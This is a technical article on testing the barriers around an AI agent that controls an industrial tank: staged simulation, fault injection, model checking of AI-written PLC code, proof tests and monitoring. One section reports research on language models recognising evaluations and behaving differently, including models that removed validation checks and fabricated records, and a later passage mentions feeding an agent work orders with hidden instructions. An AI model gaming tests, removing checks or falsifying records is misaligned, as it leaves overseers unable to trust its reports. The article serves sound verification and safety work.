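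The technical obstacle is greater than the legal one. In a Gofore article, Anton Alexeev writes that it is still unclear how much statistical testing is enough for algorithms whose outputs vary, and he suggests that this will not be settled soon.

A buyer who is offered a "certified" agent should ask for the certificates and check whether they specify the agent, the model version, the actions the agent may take and the conditions in which the assessor tested it.

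## How are barriers tested before an agent controls a live plant?

A certificate for the tank's sensor or its agent doesn't cover the two working together, so the owner has to test them together. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to start on test equipment, where rough simulations can be repeated quickly, and then add real hardware. They say the agent should reach the live plant only after "sufficient" testing, but they don't say how much is sufficient. The owner should therefore set a criterion for each step before seeing the results, to avoid being tempted to lower the standard to match them.

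### From a simulator to limited authority

The table shows seven steps for the tank, with criteria invented for illustration.

| Step | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process simulator | The agent and the filter's logic | Bad strategies, wrong limits | Anything missing from the model, such as foam | No overflow in any listed hazard scenario |
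| Virtual controller | Also the PLC's program | Programming errors, mismatched units | Delays in the real PLC and network | Correct outputs in every scan |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the PLC | Slow responses, lost messages | Faults in sensors, valves and pipes | Return to ordinary control within 30 seconds of losing the agent |
| Factory acceptance test | The complete control system, at the supplier's works | Missing or faulty functions | Wiring and conditions on site | The owner has seen every specified function work |
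| Site acceptance test | Also the installed sensors and valves | Crossed wires, slow valves | Rare operating conditions | The trip stops the highest inflow in time |
| Shadow mode | Live plant data | Odd or missing data, needless blocks by the filter | The effects of the agent's commands | A month without an unexplained dangerous request |
| Limited authority | The agent's control of the plant, in a narrow range | How the plant responds to the agent | Behaviour outside that range | No demands on the trip, and an explanation for every block by the filter |

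A process simulator for the tank needs little more than the level equation and a pump that can fail. It can simulate months of operation in an hour, enough to show whether an agent keeps the level too close to the rim.

A virtual controller is software that imitates a PLC and runs the plant's actual control program. It catches errors in how the agent and the program exchange data. For example, if the agent requests an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute but the program uses litres a minute, the program sets the inflow to 1 litre a minute and almost closes the valve.

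Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real PLC to a simulator, which generates the sensor signals and reads the PLC's valve commands. Testers can then unplug the network cable and time how long the PLC takes to return to ordinary control.

The supplier runs the factory acceptance test before delivery, with the owner watching. The site acceptance test follows installation, often with water in place of a hazardous liquid. On the tank, this second test might show that the trip's shut-off valve takes 45 seconds to close instead of the 30 on its data sheet. With the pump stopped and an inflow of 1.5 cubic metres a minute, the level would then rise 28 centimetres after the trip acts, instead of 19. A trip point of 3.8 metres, which would be low enough if the valve closed in 30 seconds, would let the tank overflow.

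In shadow mode, the agent receives live data, and a program records its commands without carrying them out. This exposes the agent to real noise, missing readings and badly written work orders at no risk to the plant. However, the recording doesn't show what the commands would have done. If the agent requests an inflow 0.1 cubic metres a minute higher than the real one, the level should be half a metre higher after ten minutes, but the agent keeps receiving readings from a tank that its command didn't affect.

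Shadow mode can hide slow drift for the same reason. In Rosenthal's simulated distillation column, the language model changed its target to follow the purity as it drifted. In shadow mode, the ordinary controls would have held the purity steady, so the drift might never have begun.

Under limited authority, the agent controls the plant within a narrow range. The tank's owner could let it set the inflow within 0.05 cubic metres a minute of the outflow, during the day and with an operator present. If the agent always chose the maximum inflow, the level would take 80 minutes to rise from 2 metres to the rim. The owner can widen the range in stages and narrow it again after a model update. Good behaviour when the level is near 2 metres is still weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it is near 3.5 metres.

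### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa's AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia went through some of these steps. They run the acid gas removal unit, which uses an amine solution to wash carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) says it first built a simulator of the plant to train the agents, then evaluated their reliability. It connected them to the plant's production control system, CENTUM VP, so they could use the existing safety functions. The rollout had three phases, adding one section after another until the agents controlled the unit's core process.

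Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulator tests included a wide range of disturbances and that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained "fully intact". Keeping the interlocks is the right design, but CENTUM VP is the ordinary control system, and neither account makes clear whether the safety functions include a separate SIS.

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way. These are mainly efficiency gains. A steadier process probably places fewer demands on the interlocks, but the announcement doesn't give the number of demands before or after the change. Aramco's part of the announcement is a senior vice president's statement about efficiency, sustainability and shareholder value, and it includes no safety results.

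Neither account reports how closely the simulator matched the plant, which faults it included, whether the agents spent time in shadow mode, or what they had to achieve before each new phase. Other plant owners can therefore copy the order of the steps but can't tell how demanding each one was.

### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, testers introduce a fault and check that the barriers respond correctly. They can do most of this testing with a simulator or with hardware in the loop, where an overflow does no harm.

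| Where the fault is | What the tester does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Freezes the ordinary level reading at 1.5 metres while the tank fills | A comparison with the flow meters raises an alarm, and the trip acts on its own sensor |
| Sensor | Makes the ordinary level reading 0.3 metres too low | The filter's safety margin keeps the level below the trip point |
| Communications | Holds back the agent's requests for a minute, then delivers them all at once | The PLC discards the old requests and holds the level at 2 metres |
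| Agent | Replaces it with a script that always requests the maximum inflow | The filter reduces the inflow as the tank fills |
| Filter | Stops its program | The PLC returns to ordinary control instead of keeping the last inflow |

The script is a better test of the filter than the real agent, which may rarely request anything dangerous. It also lets the tester predict the result exactly. Suppose the filter uses the earlier barrier function with a maximum permitted level of 3.4 metres. If the tank starts at 2 metres, the level should reach 2.88 metres after ten minutes and 3.33 metres after half an hour. A faster rise means something is wrong with the filter or its readings.

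*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a planner that ignored the rules in simulated missions such as medical evacuation. The planner reached a forbidden state in most runs without a filter and in none with one.

Faults in the filter itself are easy to overlook. If the filter's program stops while inflow exceeds outflow by 0.28 cubic metres a minute, and the PLC keeps the setting that causes this, the level rises from 2 metres to the trip point in about 13 minutes. A filter that keeps running but passes every command is harder to detect, so the owner should also test the trip with the filter bypassed.

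Random simulation is a slow way to find dangerous combinations of faults. Suppose the pump stops once a year, and the level sensor sticks once in ten years and stays stuck for a day. A random simulation would have the pump stop while the sensor is stuck only about once in 3,650 simulated years, but a tester can set up this case in a minute.

A more efficient plan starts from the causes in the risk calculation. Testing the five faults in the table from three starting levels and at three inflows takes 45 runs, and testing every pair of faults takes another 90. These 135 runs cover only the listed faults, so they don't include foam if nobody thought to list it. The share of failed runs isn't a PFD, because calculating one would require the tank's operational profile, which is the mix of situations the tank meets in real use and how often each occurs.

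Tests outside normal limits can reveal faults that ordinary operation doesn't. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written control programs with normal readings and with readings beyond their limits. Of all the checks on one language model's programs, 7.1% found a wrong value in normal operation and 17.3% found one when a reading was beyond its limit. The tests may not have covered the two conditions equally, so these figures aren't failure rates for each condition. But testing only normal operation would have left out the conditions that produced about 70% of the wrong values.

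### Model checking code that an agent wrote

When an engineering agent writes PLC code, ordinary tests can miss a fault that appears only after an unusual series of inputs. Model checking searches for such a series mathematically. The method relies on the PLC's scan cycle, which typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds. In each cycle, the PLC reads its inputs, runs the program once and updates its outputs.

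The engineer first writes a property, a statement that must be true after every scan. For the tank's trip, the property could be that whenever the level reading is 3.8 metres or more, the program commands the shut-off valve to close. A tool translates the program into a mathematical model in which the inputs can take any permitted values in each scan. The model checker then searches every state that the program can reach, and it can check many at once. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a method that can cover all 65,536 values of a 16-bit number in a single query. If the program can break the property, the checker gives a counterexample, which is a series of inputs that leads the program to break it.

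For example, suppose an agent writes a trip program that closes the valve when the level rises past 3.8 metres and opens it when an operator presses a reset button. A tester who raises the level to 3.9 metres sees the valve close, so the program passes. The model checker finds this counterexample:

| Scan | Level reading | Reset pressed | Valve command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 metres | No | Open |
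| 2 | 3.9 metres | No | Close |
| 3 | 3.9 metres | Yes | Open |

The reset opens the valve while the tank is still too full. The valve then stays open, because the level is already above 3.8 metres and can't rise past it again. A correct program would check in every scan whether the level is above the limit and ignore the reset until the level had fallen below it.

A bounded check covers only a fixed number of scans, so finding no counterexample doesn't always prove that a property holds. At 100 milliseconds each, 1,000 scans cover 100 seconds, so the check would miss a fault that first appears after two minutes. Dantas and colleagues use k-induction, which first shows that the property holds for the first k scans. It then shows that if the property holds for any k scans in a row, it also holds for the next one. Together, these two results cover every future scan. The tool classified 18 benchmark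 programs correctly, though this is a small set.

Model checking also works on real safety systems. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) checked the complete program that keeps people out of radiation areas at the GSI accelerator centre in Germany. The program has too many configurations to test every one. One team wrote the requirements, another wrote the program and a third checked it, and they corrected discrepancies until the requirements and the program matched. Some functions came from the PLC's manufacturer, which hides their code, so the checkers wrote substitutes based on documentation and simulations. The proof therefore depends on how accurately those substitutes reproduce the original functions. The case shows that the method is practical, but it doesn't show how well AI agents write code, because people wrote this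 program.

Tu and colleagues tested code written by seven language models on 117 tasks, and an average of 72.6% of the programs passed model checking. To pass, a program needed proofs for at least 80% of its properties, so it could pass with its most important safety property unproven. In a separate set of programs, the checker could neither prove nor disprove any of the 174 properties of the programs with timers. This is a serious gap for a trip that has to act within a set time, although newer tools such as the one from Dantas and colleagues may narrow it. The properties can also be wrong. Before the tests, engineers found and repaired faulty checks in 43 of the 117 tasks.

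Running the code reveals other errors. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared AI-written programs with reference programs after every scan. About 84% compiled into runnable code, but only 72% behaved correctly. In a closer study of 157 faulty programs, checking only every fifth scan missed 34 of them, and checking only the last scan missed 98. A wrong output can disappear after a scan or two, but by then it may have started a pump or reset a trip.

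In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected AI-written programs to simulated lifts, conveyors and grippers. Programs written by GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In the hard cases that ran, the programs broke a safety rule 65% of the time in motion tasks and 32% of the time in material-handling tasks. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which may do better.

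One program in that study passed the property checks generated by the same agent system that wrote it, but it couldn't complete the task. Both the code and the properties required confirmation that a receiver had the workpiece before the machine released it. In the simulated plant, the machine had to release the workpiece first, so the program waited forever. So if an agent writes the tank's trip program, an engineer should write the properties independently, based on the plant's requirements.

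### When the simulator differs from the plant

A barrier can pass every simulated test if the simulator contains the same mistake as the design. Kim and colleagues haven't compared their simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. Their model also leaves out contact forces, so a gripper that holds a part firmly in the simulation might drop it in a factory.

The tank's owner can measure part of the difference between the simulator and the real tank by feeding a month of recorded inflows and outflows into the simulator and comparing the simulated level with the recorded one. But most records come from normal operation, and a simulator that is accurate to 2 centimetres when the tank is half full may be wrong near the rim, where the tests matter most.

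The owner can also vary the simulator's assumptions, for example by testing closing times from 20 to 60 seconds instead of only 30, and by adding sensor errors and message delays. At 60 seconds, the level rises about 38 centimetres after the trip acts, so the trip point would have to be 3.62 metres or lower. The owner could then lower the trip point or set a maximum closing time for the site acceptance test. Similar variation is useful when training a learned controller, which could otherwise learn to rely on a quirk of the simulator, such as a pump that always restarts after a minute.

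### When a language model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The measurements below involve the kind of model that a plant agent might use, but none of them comes from an industrial plant.

Models can do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) examined how six models responded to warnings during a task. All six did worse in the safety test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, but also in 5% to 24% of real ones.

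The models' success depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they knew it was a test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly concluded that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. At the tank, an agent might mistake a genuine warning that a technician is working on the pump for a planted trick and ignore it. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models are a small sample.

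The effect can also go the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which a line added to a task said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not.

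AI models appear to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The article criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) says that OpenAI's newest card also reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

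A model that runs on the plant's own computers can still recognize a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating it. Tu and colleagues use this model on company computers to help write PLC code.

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so searching an agent's reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test" can miss it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal signals researchers can inspect, and found that those signals, the models' written statements and the effect of altering the signals don't always agree.

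One way developers can reduce the problem is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. Infobae notes that models may still detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses of their tools. Similarly, a perfectly smooth level reading could reveal that a tank is simulated.

Developers can also suppress the model's internal signals of test awareness. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly (thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Tests run without this suppression may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it was. A plant owner who rents a model over the internet can't use this method because it requires access to the model's internals.

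OpenAI also gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents caught models that had removed validation checks blocking their progress, and others that had fabricated records. Either failure would be dangerous on the tank.

The tank's owner can run each scenario several times, with and without a statement that it is a test, and with different stated purposes. If the agent's choices change, the test results are a poor guide to live operation. Shadow mode uses real data, but the agent can still detect it, because the flow meter doesn't move when the agent requests a higher inflow. The owner should therefore compare the agent's choices in the first weeks of limited authority with its earlier choices in similar conditions. Tests of the filter and the trip avoid this problem if they replace the agent with the script that always requests the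 maximum inflow, which doesn't use a language model.

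## How are barriers tested while the plant is running?

The tests before start-up show that the tank's trip works on the day of the test. Its valve could seize a month later, and nobody would notice until the trip was next needed. Plant owners look for such hidden failures with proof tests. IEC 61511, as quoted in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017), defines a proof test as a periodic test for dangerous hidden failures in an SIS, so that a repair can make the system as good as new, or nearly so. Owners can test the barriers around an AI agent in a similar way, although there is much less experience with this.

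### What a proof test exercises

A full proof test of the trip checks the sensor, the logic and the valve together. Technicians raise the liquid to 3.8 metres and check that the valve starts to close at that level, shuts completely within 30 seconds and doesn't leak. They also disconnect the sensor and cut the power, because the valve should close in those cases too. Simulating a high level with an electrical signal tests the logic and the valve, but not whether the sensor detects liquid. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, accept tests of one part at a time, provided the owner counts only the parts included as tested and tests the rest separately.

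Technicians should record the condition of the equipment as they found it and as they left it. If they clean a blocked sensor before the test, the trip passes and the dangerous failure goes unrecorded. Green and Bell also recommend comparing each result with earlier ones. Closing times of 24, 26 and 29 seconds in three successive years are all passes, but they show a slowing trend that may lead to a failure at the next test.

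HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that owners' tests sometimes miss hidden failures because technicians can't test a part while the process is running, or can't test it without exposing themselves to pressure or toxic material. A test can also cause a failure, for example if a technician calibrates a sensor wrongly or forgets to reconnect it.

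Technicians often bypass part of the trip during a test to avoid shutting down the process, which leaves the tank without that protection. Hauge and Lundteigen want written rules for when staff may set a bypass, how they remove it and check that it is gone, and how one shift tells the next about it. A bypass left in place for a month removes the trip for 8% of the year, whereas the risk calculation allows for 1%. The owner should also take the agent off control during a bypass and have an operator watch the level, because there is one fewer barrier to stop the agent's mistakes.

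Closing the valve completely interrupts production, so some plants add a partial stroke test, which moves the valve 15% or 20% of the way and back. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give an example based on failure records and expert judgement:

| Hidden valve failure | Share of dangerous hidden failures | Share a partial test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
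| Starts late | 16% | 100% |
| Moves too slowly | 24% | 70% |
| Stops before it is closed | 8% | 0% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

The test could reveal about 65% of these failures. Rausand and Lundteigen multiply this by 0.89 because the test equipment can give a wrong result, which leaves 58%. A valve that always jams halfway would pass the test. If the inflow were 1.5 cubic metres a minute and the valve let half of it through while the pump was stopped, the liquid would rise from the trip point to the rim in about half a minute.

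### From a failure rate to a PFD

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and technicians test the trip every T hours, find every failure and repair it. At a time t after a test, the probability that the trip has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The probability therefore rises in nearly a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

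average PFD ≈ λT/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this is also the average share of time the trip is out of action.

The tank's original trip had a hidden failure once in 50 years, or 2.3 times in a million hours. Suppose the owner replaces it with one that has a hidden failure once in a million hours. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the average PFD is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, which is inside the SIL 2 band.

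Now suppose the test finds only a share C of the failures. The rest stay hidden until the owner overhauls or replaces the trip after M hours, unless a demand reveals them first. The two groups add up:

average PFD ≈ CλT/2 + (1−C)λM/2.

If the yearly test detects 90% of failures and the trip serves 20 years without a fuller test, its average probability of failure on demand is 0.0039 + 0.0088 = 0.0127. This is too high for SIL 2 and above the 0.01 used in the risk calculation, even though the trip may have passed every test. Failures that the test can't detect contribute more than two thirds of the total.

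The 20-year average also masks a rise in the trip's PFD, from 0.0044 in the first year to above 0.01 from the eighth year and about 0.021 in the twentieth. Repeating the same test every month would lower the average only to 0.0091, while a complete overhaul after ten years would lower it to 0.0083. The owner therefore gains more from finding the failures that the test misses than from running the test more often. However, C is the least certain number in the formula, because engineers usually estimate it from an analysis of possible failures and their own judgement.

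The formula also works for partial valve tests, where T is the interval between partial tests and M is the interval between full tests. The valve in the earlier certificate example had a PFD of 0.0065 with yearly tests. Adding a monthly partial test that finds 58% of failures would cut this to about 0.003. Some owners instead use the improvement to postpone full tests, which saves money but leaves leaks and half-closed valves undetected for longer.

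Frequent demands on a safety function make it harder to choose how often to test it. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) calculates the test frequency for a safety function on a flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. At two demands a year, the function needs 3.6 tests a year to meet its risk target. At 20 demands, it needs 36, which would be impractical and could wear out the equipment. Rating the function by its failures per hour avoids this result, but the owner can't use that rating to decide how often to test.

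Lundteigen and colleagues suggest counting successful responses to real demands as part of the testing, and call for guidance on how to do so. They also point out that IEC 61511 sets a stricter hardware rule for functions that face more than one demand a year. Under that rule, a SIL 2 function must still work after any single failure, so the tank's trip, with its one sensor and one valve, would no longer qualify. An agent that drives the level up to the trip point twice a year could therefore force the owner to buy more equipment.

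### Tests for the barriers around the agent

The run-time filter needs regular tests too, whether or not it gets credit in the risk calculation. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* recommends thorough testing for every system that reduces a safety risk, not only the SIS. But Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* finds very little guidance for systems that don't have to reduce risk by a factor of ten. The intervals and criteria below are therefore illustrations for the tank.

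| Test | How often | Pass criterion | Danger to the running process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send forbidden commands to the filter with its output isolated | Weekly, and after every change to the filter | Every output matches the calculated limit | Low, if ordinary control runs the tank and the tester reconnects the filter afterwards |
| Rehearse the loss of the agent | Monthly | Ordinary control resumes within 30 seconds | A small rise or fall in the level |
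| Try to exceed the agent's access rights with harmless requests | Yearly, and after every change to accounts or firewalls | The system refuses and logs each request | An old controller may react badly to an unexpected message |
| Reconstruct decisions from the logs | Monthly | A person who wasn't on duty can explain all of 20 randomly chosen changes | None |
| Test the filter, PLC and valve together | Yearly | The level stays below a temporary, lower limit | Moderate, so an operator stands by |

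For the first test, the tester puts the tank on ordinary control, so the PLC does not use the filter, and then requests an inflow of 1.5 cubic metres a minute. With a level of 2 metres, an outflow of 1 cubic metre a minute and a filter limit of 3.4 metres, the filter should reduce the request to 1.28 cubic metres a minute. With a simulated level of 3.3 metres, the filter should reduce the request to 1.02. The tester should also send a permitted request, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

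Like a partial valve test, this leaves out the end of the chain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, because one faulty sensor or late message can make both a filter and its fallback fail. The owner can do this on the live tank by temporarily lowering the filter's limit to 2.3 metres and running the script that always requests the maximum inflow. From 2 metres, the level should reach 2.19 metres after ten minutes and stay below 2.3. If the filter fails, the level rises by 25 centimetres a minute, so the operator has about seven minutes to stop the flow before the trip acts. This test is safer than a bypass because the tank stays protected if someone forgets to restore the limit, although it holds less.

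Even the combined test assumes that the level reading is right. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) describes a safety gate for AI agents on power grids that addresses a similar weakness. The gate uses a probe, a deliberate test action, to check whether its digital twin predicts the grid's response correctly. The PLC could probe the tank in a similar way by raising the inflow by 0.05 cubic metres a minute for two minutes while the outflow stays constant. The level should rise by 5 centimetres. If the reading doesn't change, the sensor may be stuck.

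The tester first simulates the loss of the agent by cutting its network link. At 2 metres, the filter allows a surplus of at most 0.28 cubic metres a minute, so the level rises by no more than 7 centimetres in 30 seconds if the pump keeps running. A frozen agent is harder to detect than a missing one because its last request may stay in the buffer, where the PLC's program would collect it every ten seconds as if it were new. The tester should also leave an old request in the buffer and check that the program rejects it.

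For the access test, the tester uses the agent's own account to try to set the trip's limit to its current value, 3.8 metres, so the limit stays the same even if the access check fails to block the change. The best time for this is during the yearly proof test, while the tank is idle.

To check the logs, a reviewer matches each change with the readings at that moment, the model version, the agent's request and the filter's decision. The reviewer should use the valve's position sensor, not the agent's report, to determine how the valve moved.

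The owner can't use the λT/2 formula to calculate the filter's PFD from these tests, because the formula covers only random hardware failures, not programming errors. The owner therefore has to repeat the test after every change. The filter may also have to act many times a day. If it fails silently the day after a weekly test, the agent could run without it for six days.

Proof tests of an SIS are established practice, and British inspectors check them against HSE's guidance. The agent tests in the table use the same method, but they are proposals, not documented plant routine. Research doesn't yet offer a complete alternative. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards and don't connect requirements, simulation, operating evidence and audits. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting established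 methods such as fault injection to agents based on language models as an open question.

### Monitoring between tests

Monitoring can reveal trouble that starts the day after a test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in physical machines generally, lists what an owner should define for each condition: the assumption, the signal and how often to read it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person who resolves the problem. For the tank, with thresholds invented for illustration, the list could look like this:

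| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip rarely has to act | Trip log, continuously | One demand | Return to ordinary control at once | Safety engineer |
| The agent seldom requests an unsafe inflow | Filter log, hourly | Twice the usual number of blocks in a day | Narrow the agent's range within an hour | Shift supervisor |
| The level stays away from the limit | Level, every second | Above 3.5 metres | Return to ordinary control at once | Shift supervisor |
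| The agent has room for error | Level history, daily | Above 3 metres for more than 5% of the day | Narrow the agent's range the same day | Process engineer |
| The plant resembles the training data | Outflow, every minute | One hour outside the range in the training data | Return to ordinary control within ten minutes | Process engineer |
| The level sensor is accurate | Difference from the trip's sensor, every second | More than 10 centimetres for a minute | Return to ordinary control at once | Instrument technician |

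Counting demands on the trip is the most direct check on the risk calculation, but it is slow. With a separate alarm in place, the trip should have to act only once in 20 years, so even one demand is reason to withdraw the agent until someone finds the cause. The owner should also count upsets that the operator stopped, because they show sooner whether the assumed rate of 0.5 upsets a year was too low.

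Blocked commands are more frequent and can give an earlier warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats frequent filter activation as a possible sign of shrinking safety margins, even if no single event is a failure. The owner still has to sort the blocks by cause. In Rosenthal's simulated column, most occurred because the normal target lay exactly on a limit. A sudden fall to zero is also worth investigating, because the filter may have stopped checking commands.

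The time the tank level spends near the limit can reveal a change in the agent's behaviour that the filter never blocks. An agent that used to keep the level at 2 metres and now keeps it at 3.2 may be following every rule, but it leaves less time to respond if the pump stops. If the level rises above 3.5 metres, a bad request is probably not the only cause, because the filter should have kept the level below 3.4. The filter, its readings or the pump may have failed.

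The PLC has to apply the fastest thresholds itself. If the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the level rises from 3.5 metres to the trip point in just over a minute, too fast for the control room to discuss a response. The monitoring software can also fail or use old readings, so the PLC's fallback should keep working without it.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of true ones. Suppose the agent goes wrong on one day a year and a monitor always detects it, but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal days. The owner gets between three and four false alarms for every true one. When a signal is uncertain, narrowing the agent's range is sensible because it disrupts the plant less than switching the agent off. Once the agent has lost authority, a named person should find the cause and then decide when to restore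 it. If the PLC returned control to the agent as soon as the level fell below 3.5 metres, the agent could repeat the same mistake all night.

Ottermo (2023) reports in *New knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector* that, even for conventional safety equipment, staff still spend considerable effort extracting and interpreting data from several systems to monitor its condition. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), the successor to Hauge and Lundteigen's report, covers monitoring and methods for updating failure rates and test intervals. An owner who already follows such a guideline could add the agent's indicators to the same review.

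### Why testers rarely attack a live plant

The harmless access requests show whether a known rule works, but not whether an attacker could find a way around it. In an office, a security team can attack the live network to look for one, and restart any computer that crashes. At the tank, a crashed PLC could leave the inlet valve open until the tank overflows, and restarting the PLC would not undo the spill. CISA warns that even a network scan can knock old equipment offline.

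CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular offensive security assessments of AI systems. They include such assessments in an example where the AI can only read plant data, so an agent that sets the inflow needs more caution.

The owner can run most attack tests away from the running plant. The team can send malformed messages to a spare PLC with the same program and settings to see whether it crashes, and can give a copy of the agent work orders with hidden instructions while its commands go to a simulator. On the live network, the team can examine a copy of the traffic without sending anything, and compare the firewall's rules with the list of permitted connections. These substitutes miss differences between the copy and the plant, such as a forgotten modem or a changed password. The team can look for these in a limited attack test during a planned shutdown, with the tank empty and the inlet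 closed by hand.

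## How much operating evidence is enough, and when does it expire?

Proof tests miss some failures. A programming error in the tank's trip or a gap in the agent's training may have no effect until an unusual situation arises. Plant owners therefore also argue that a system that has worked for years will keep working. That argument is stronger the more often the system has had to act, and the more closely its future use resembles its past use.

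### From successes to a claim

If the trip's PFD is p and the results of demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 would get through 100 demands without a failure 37% of the time, so 100 successes are poor evidence that the PFD is below 0.01.

To claim a PFD below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the owner needs a run so long that a trip with a PFD of 0.01 would achieve it at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives

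n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 and 95% confidence, n is 299. The last column below assumes that the trip has to act 0.5 times a year, as it did when the agent's display hid the alarm.

| PFD below | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Tank-years for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 598 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5,990 |
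| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 59,912 |

If each tank's trip faces 0.1 demands a year, it takes 2,990 tank-years to accumulate 299 demands. If a separate alarm lets the operator stop nine upsets in ten before the trip has to act, accumulating those demands takes ten times as long. Better barriers elsewhere therefore reduce what an owner can learn about the trip from real demands. A single failure raises the requirement from 299 demands to 473, even if nobody changes the trip afterwards.

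For equipment that works continuously, the owner counts hours instead. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, at 95% confidence, takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one unit. The learned controller at ENEOS Materials has run for about 35,000 hours. Even if it had no dangerous failures in that time, its record would support only a claim of fewer than 0.75 a year. Matching IEC 61511's limit of one in 100,000 hours would take 34 years without a dangerous failure.

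### Two papers from 1993

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). The first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

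Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. For one experimental program, this method predicted that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the software was good enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t is

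t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of failure is one half. On this reasoning, a controller that has run for four years without a failure has a 50% chance of failing within the next four.

They applied similar reasoning to development methods. If all n products of a method have been good, and nothing else is known about the method, the expected chance that the next one is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an engineering agent that has written ten correct trip programs out of ten, the expected chance of getting the eleventh right is about 92%. An 8% chance of a faulty trip program is far too high, so engineers still have to check the eleventh.

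Both papers concern much stricter targets than most plants need. To show that the tank's agent causes fewer than 0.5 upsets a year, the owner needs only six tank-years without an upset. It therefore makes sense to claim only modest reliability for the agent and to rely on the trip, because engineers can show how reliable the trip is using established methods as well as operating records.

### Faster ways to gather evidence

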